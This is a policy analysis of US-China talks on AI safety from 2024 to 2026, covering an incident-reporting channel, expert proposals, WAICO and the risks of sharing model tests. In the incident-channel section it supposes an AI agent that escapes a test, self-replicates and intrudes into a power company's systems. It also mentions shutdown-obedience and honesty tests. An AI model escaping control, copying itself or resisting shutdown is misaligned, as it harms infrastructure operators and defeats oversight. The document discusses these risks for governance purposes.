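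The Geneva talks still led to an agreement later in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no means of verification, and neither military much wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But it gave both countries a text to build on. According to AI Safety in China, the two countries did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after Geneva.

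The US government was part of the reason. The same participant told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely, so the gap is poor evidence that China alone was unwilling.

### The dialogue agreed in 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The following week, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. The sociologist Junmin Wang, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

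The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more enthusiastic. He counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested a broader agenda. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off.

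Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that people doubted the talks would happen at all because earlier efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or stopped over unrelated disputes. Meanwhile, Chinese state media accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

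On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. Experts told Lim and Kok that cybersecurity was a promising subject because both countries are vulnerable, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

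China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The setting has advantages because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention. But it also puts AI safety in the same talks as tariffs and investment, so either government could withhold cooperation on safety to gain concessions on other issues. It is unclear whether either delegation included people who test AI models.

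The agreement came a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly the same. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announces another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November". Both also announce a communication channel, for "SI incidents" in the White House text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

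According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference hardly matters as long as both terms mean the same thing. A disagreement about what counts as an "incident" could make the AI safety channel useless, and neither announcement defines the word.

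### What happened in November

China had a list of subjects for the November session. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. They said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary sees three ways forward:

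- The two countries could define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and agree on grades of severity.
- They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report.
- They could bring AI governance into wider exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

Bessent's list partly matched this. In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. AI safety institutes do this work, so it is a natural point for CnAISDA's members to join the talks. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

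The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue or any safety institute.

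Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention this agreement, which would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Bessent described it once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major military operations. The first is a much broader promise, since armed forces make thousands of small decisions a day with the help of software. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safest to treat this as an American description of a conversation.

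It is also unclear whether the November session took place, or who attended. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article published in Caixin on 24 November, still described it as planned for that month. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

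### How far Chinese experts' proposals got

CnAISDA has had no known role in these government talks, but people close to it published proposals for them in May. Two of them, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, work at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying leads. Fu had called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who belongs to a different policy centre, argued along similar lines. AI Safety in China summarises all three.

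| Proposal in May 2026 | Who made it | What had come of it by late November |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Xiao; Cai | Both governments agreed to one in September, without publishing any rules |
| Exchanges on how to test models | Xiao; Cai | Bessent expected them |
| Shared terms and ways of describing risk | Xiao | A Chinese commentary put this first for the November session |
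| Joint or parallel exercises that act out a crisis | Xiao | Nothing known |
| Extending the agreement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia | Sun | Nothing known |
| Detailed rules for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons | Sun | No detailed rules known, though Bessent reported a broader promise about military decisions |

The governments took up several of these ideas. Xiao had recommended this sort of agenda, limited to narrow subjects where both countries clearly share a risk, and had called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. But the United States formally proposed the incident channel, and experts in several countries had suggested similar things. The Chinese experts probably made the proposal easier for Beijing to accept, since respected scholars had already argued for it in public, which is a real but smaller contribution than originating the idea.

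Cai set conditions that are likely to come up again in any technical talks. China would exchange information on incidents and testing methods, but would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments defined by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. An American negotiator might see this warning as an attempt to loosen export controls. But the demand for reciprocity is reasonable, and designing tests together would meet it.

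### How an incident channel might work

Xiao makes a good case for the channel, warning that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and entered a Chinese power company's computers, the power company would see an intruder from the United States. If Washington called first to explain, Beijing would have a reason to wait before retaliating.

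Beijing would also need a reason to believe the explanation. CSIS points out that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have broken into American energy, water and communications networks. When reporters asked Trump in May whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said, "You know, what they do, we do too." Because the two governments hack each other, either could describe a real attack as an accident. A record of honest reports about small incidents would make a warning about a serious one more believable. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related point that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

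A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two countries already had the means to talk. An AI channel between technical staff might be more likely to keep working during a political dispute than one between ministers, because a routine report is less of a concession than taking a call during a crisis.

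A shared vocabulary for reporting incidents would help, and the reports need not reveal much. A first report on the escaped agent could state when it got out, whether it was still running, whether it had copied itself, which kinds of systems it had entered and how serious the developer thought the incident was. The report would not have to explain how the agent broke in. That detail might help the Chinese power company repair its systems, but it could also help someone else repeat the attack.

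The technical members of the Chinese association could help write these definitions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has thresholds for self-replication and hacking, and CAICT and TC260 have their own lists of risks. The Cyberspace Administration or a security agency would probably have to run the channel, because a university can't order a company to report an accident.

Abiri argues that the dialogue should soon move on to what developers have to do before they release a powerful system, because reports come only after something has gone wrong. This is right but incomplete. The United States leaves most testing before release to voluntary agreements, and China's compulsory tests mostly concern content, so each government would be asking the other for a duty that it hasn't imposed at home.

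### WAICO

China has also set up its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. That autumn, Concordia AI reported that Xi and a vice minister of foreign affairs had repeated the proposal at international meetings, though details remained sparse. WAICO launched in July 2026 with 29 founding states, none of them a major Western democracy.

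CnAISDA connects Chinese research bodies with foreign testers and scholars, while WAICO brings governments together. China presented WAICO mainly as a way to share AI's benefits and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. A ministry in a developing country may want training, computing power and affordable models well before it wants tests of whether a model can replicate itself. WAICO can help with those needs without expertise in testing frontier models.

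WAICO would also be a poor forum for limiting the most dangerous systems. The United States is not a member, so WAICO cannot set duties for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Britain, whose institute has the most experience of testing their models, is not a member either. Agreements between China and the United States, or between China and the institutes' network, would cover much more of the severe risk.

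The two kinds of organisation could still compete over standards. If WAICO recommended a Chinese safety test to its members, companies selling AI in those countries would have a reason to use it, even if the institutes' network preferred a different one. This could be useful if the test covered weapons or hacking, but it would be worrying if WAICO spread China's content standard as a safety standard. WAICO could avoid much of the problem by inviting CnAISDA and foreign institutes to design the tests for severe risks together, but it is not known to have done so.

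WAICO also helps Beijing answer a complaint about talks with Washington. Cai argues that AI governance can't become a closed club of a few technological powers, and the commentary on the November session called for more countries to have a voice. China can now discuss incidents with the United States and still tell developing countries that it hasn't left them out.

### What joint testing could give away

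Joint testing, unlike joint statements, could spread dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a bank, testers need realistic tasks and have to get the model to perform as well as it can. A partner who sees the tasks and methods might learn how to cause such harm, or how to build a model that does.

American officials have reasons to worry about hacking. In November 2025, CSIS notes, Anthropic disclosed that hackers affiliated with China had used AI in a largely autonomous espionage campaign against 30 organisations. Bessent said in November 2026 that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Three big American developers have also reported distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. A foreign tester with weeks of access to an unreleased model could collect a lot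 of answers. Chinese testers have similar reasons to keep their methods from the United States, given what Trump said about American hacking.

Partners can avoid much of this by choosing carefully what they share.

| What partners might share | What it could give away | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from a hacking or biology test | Methods of attack, or the step where a novice would fail | An outline of the skills to test, with each country writing its own tasks |
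| Techniques for getting the best out of a model | Ways to make other models more capable | A rule on how much effort testers must make |
| Access to an unreleased model | Answers that could help train a rival model | Tests by each country on its own models |
| Detailed results | Which model is best for a given attack | A grade, such as green, yellow or red |

The safer versions all make cheating easier. If China tests only Chinese models and sends the United States a grade, American officials have to trust that the test was hard and that China reported the grade honestly. This is the main difficulty with mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's test results. Participants discussed this idea at CnAISDA's closed-door meeting in July.

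Open-weight models would partly solve this problem, because both countries could download the same model, test it separately and compare grades. Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the British institute each tested ten such models for hacking and agreed on nine. Each would have some reason to trust the other's method, and they could examine the tenth to look for differences between their methods. Neither would have to reveal its test tasks. The comparison would not reveal whether a developer was hiding a more dangerous model, so it would be a better basis for mutual recognition of methods than for trust in every result.

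The risk of sharing a test also depends on its subject. An attacker can learn fairly little from tests of whether a model obeys shutdown orders or tells its supervisors the truth, but much more from tests for hacking and biological weapons. Alvin Graylin expects cooperation on misuse to succeed more easily than cooperation on loss of control. Governments understand terrorists and hackers, so they find misuse easier to agree on, even though its tests are riskier to share. Shutdown and honesty tests might be a better place for the institutes to start, and Zeng Yi's group and Concordia AI already run tests of both kinds.
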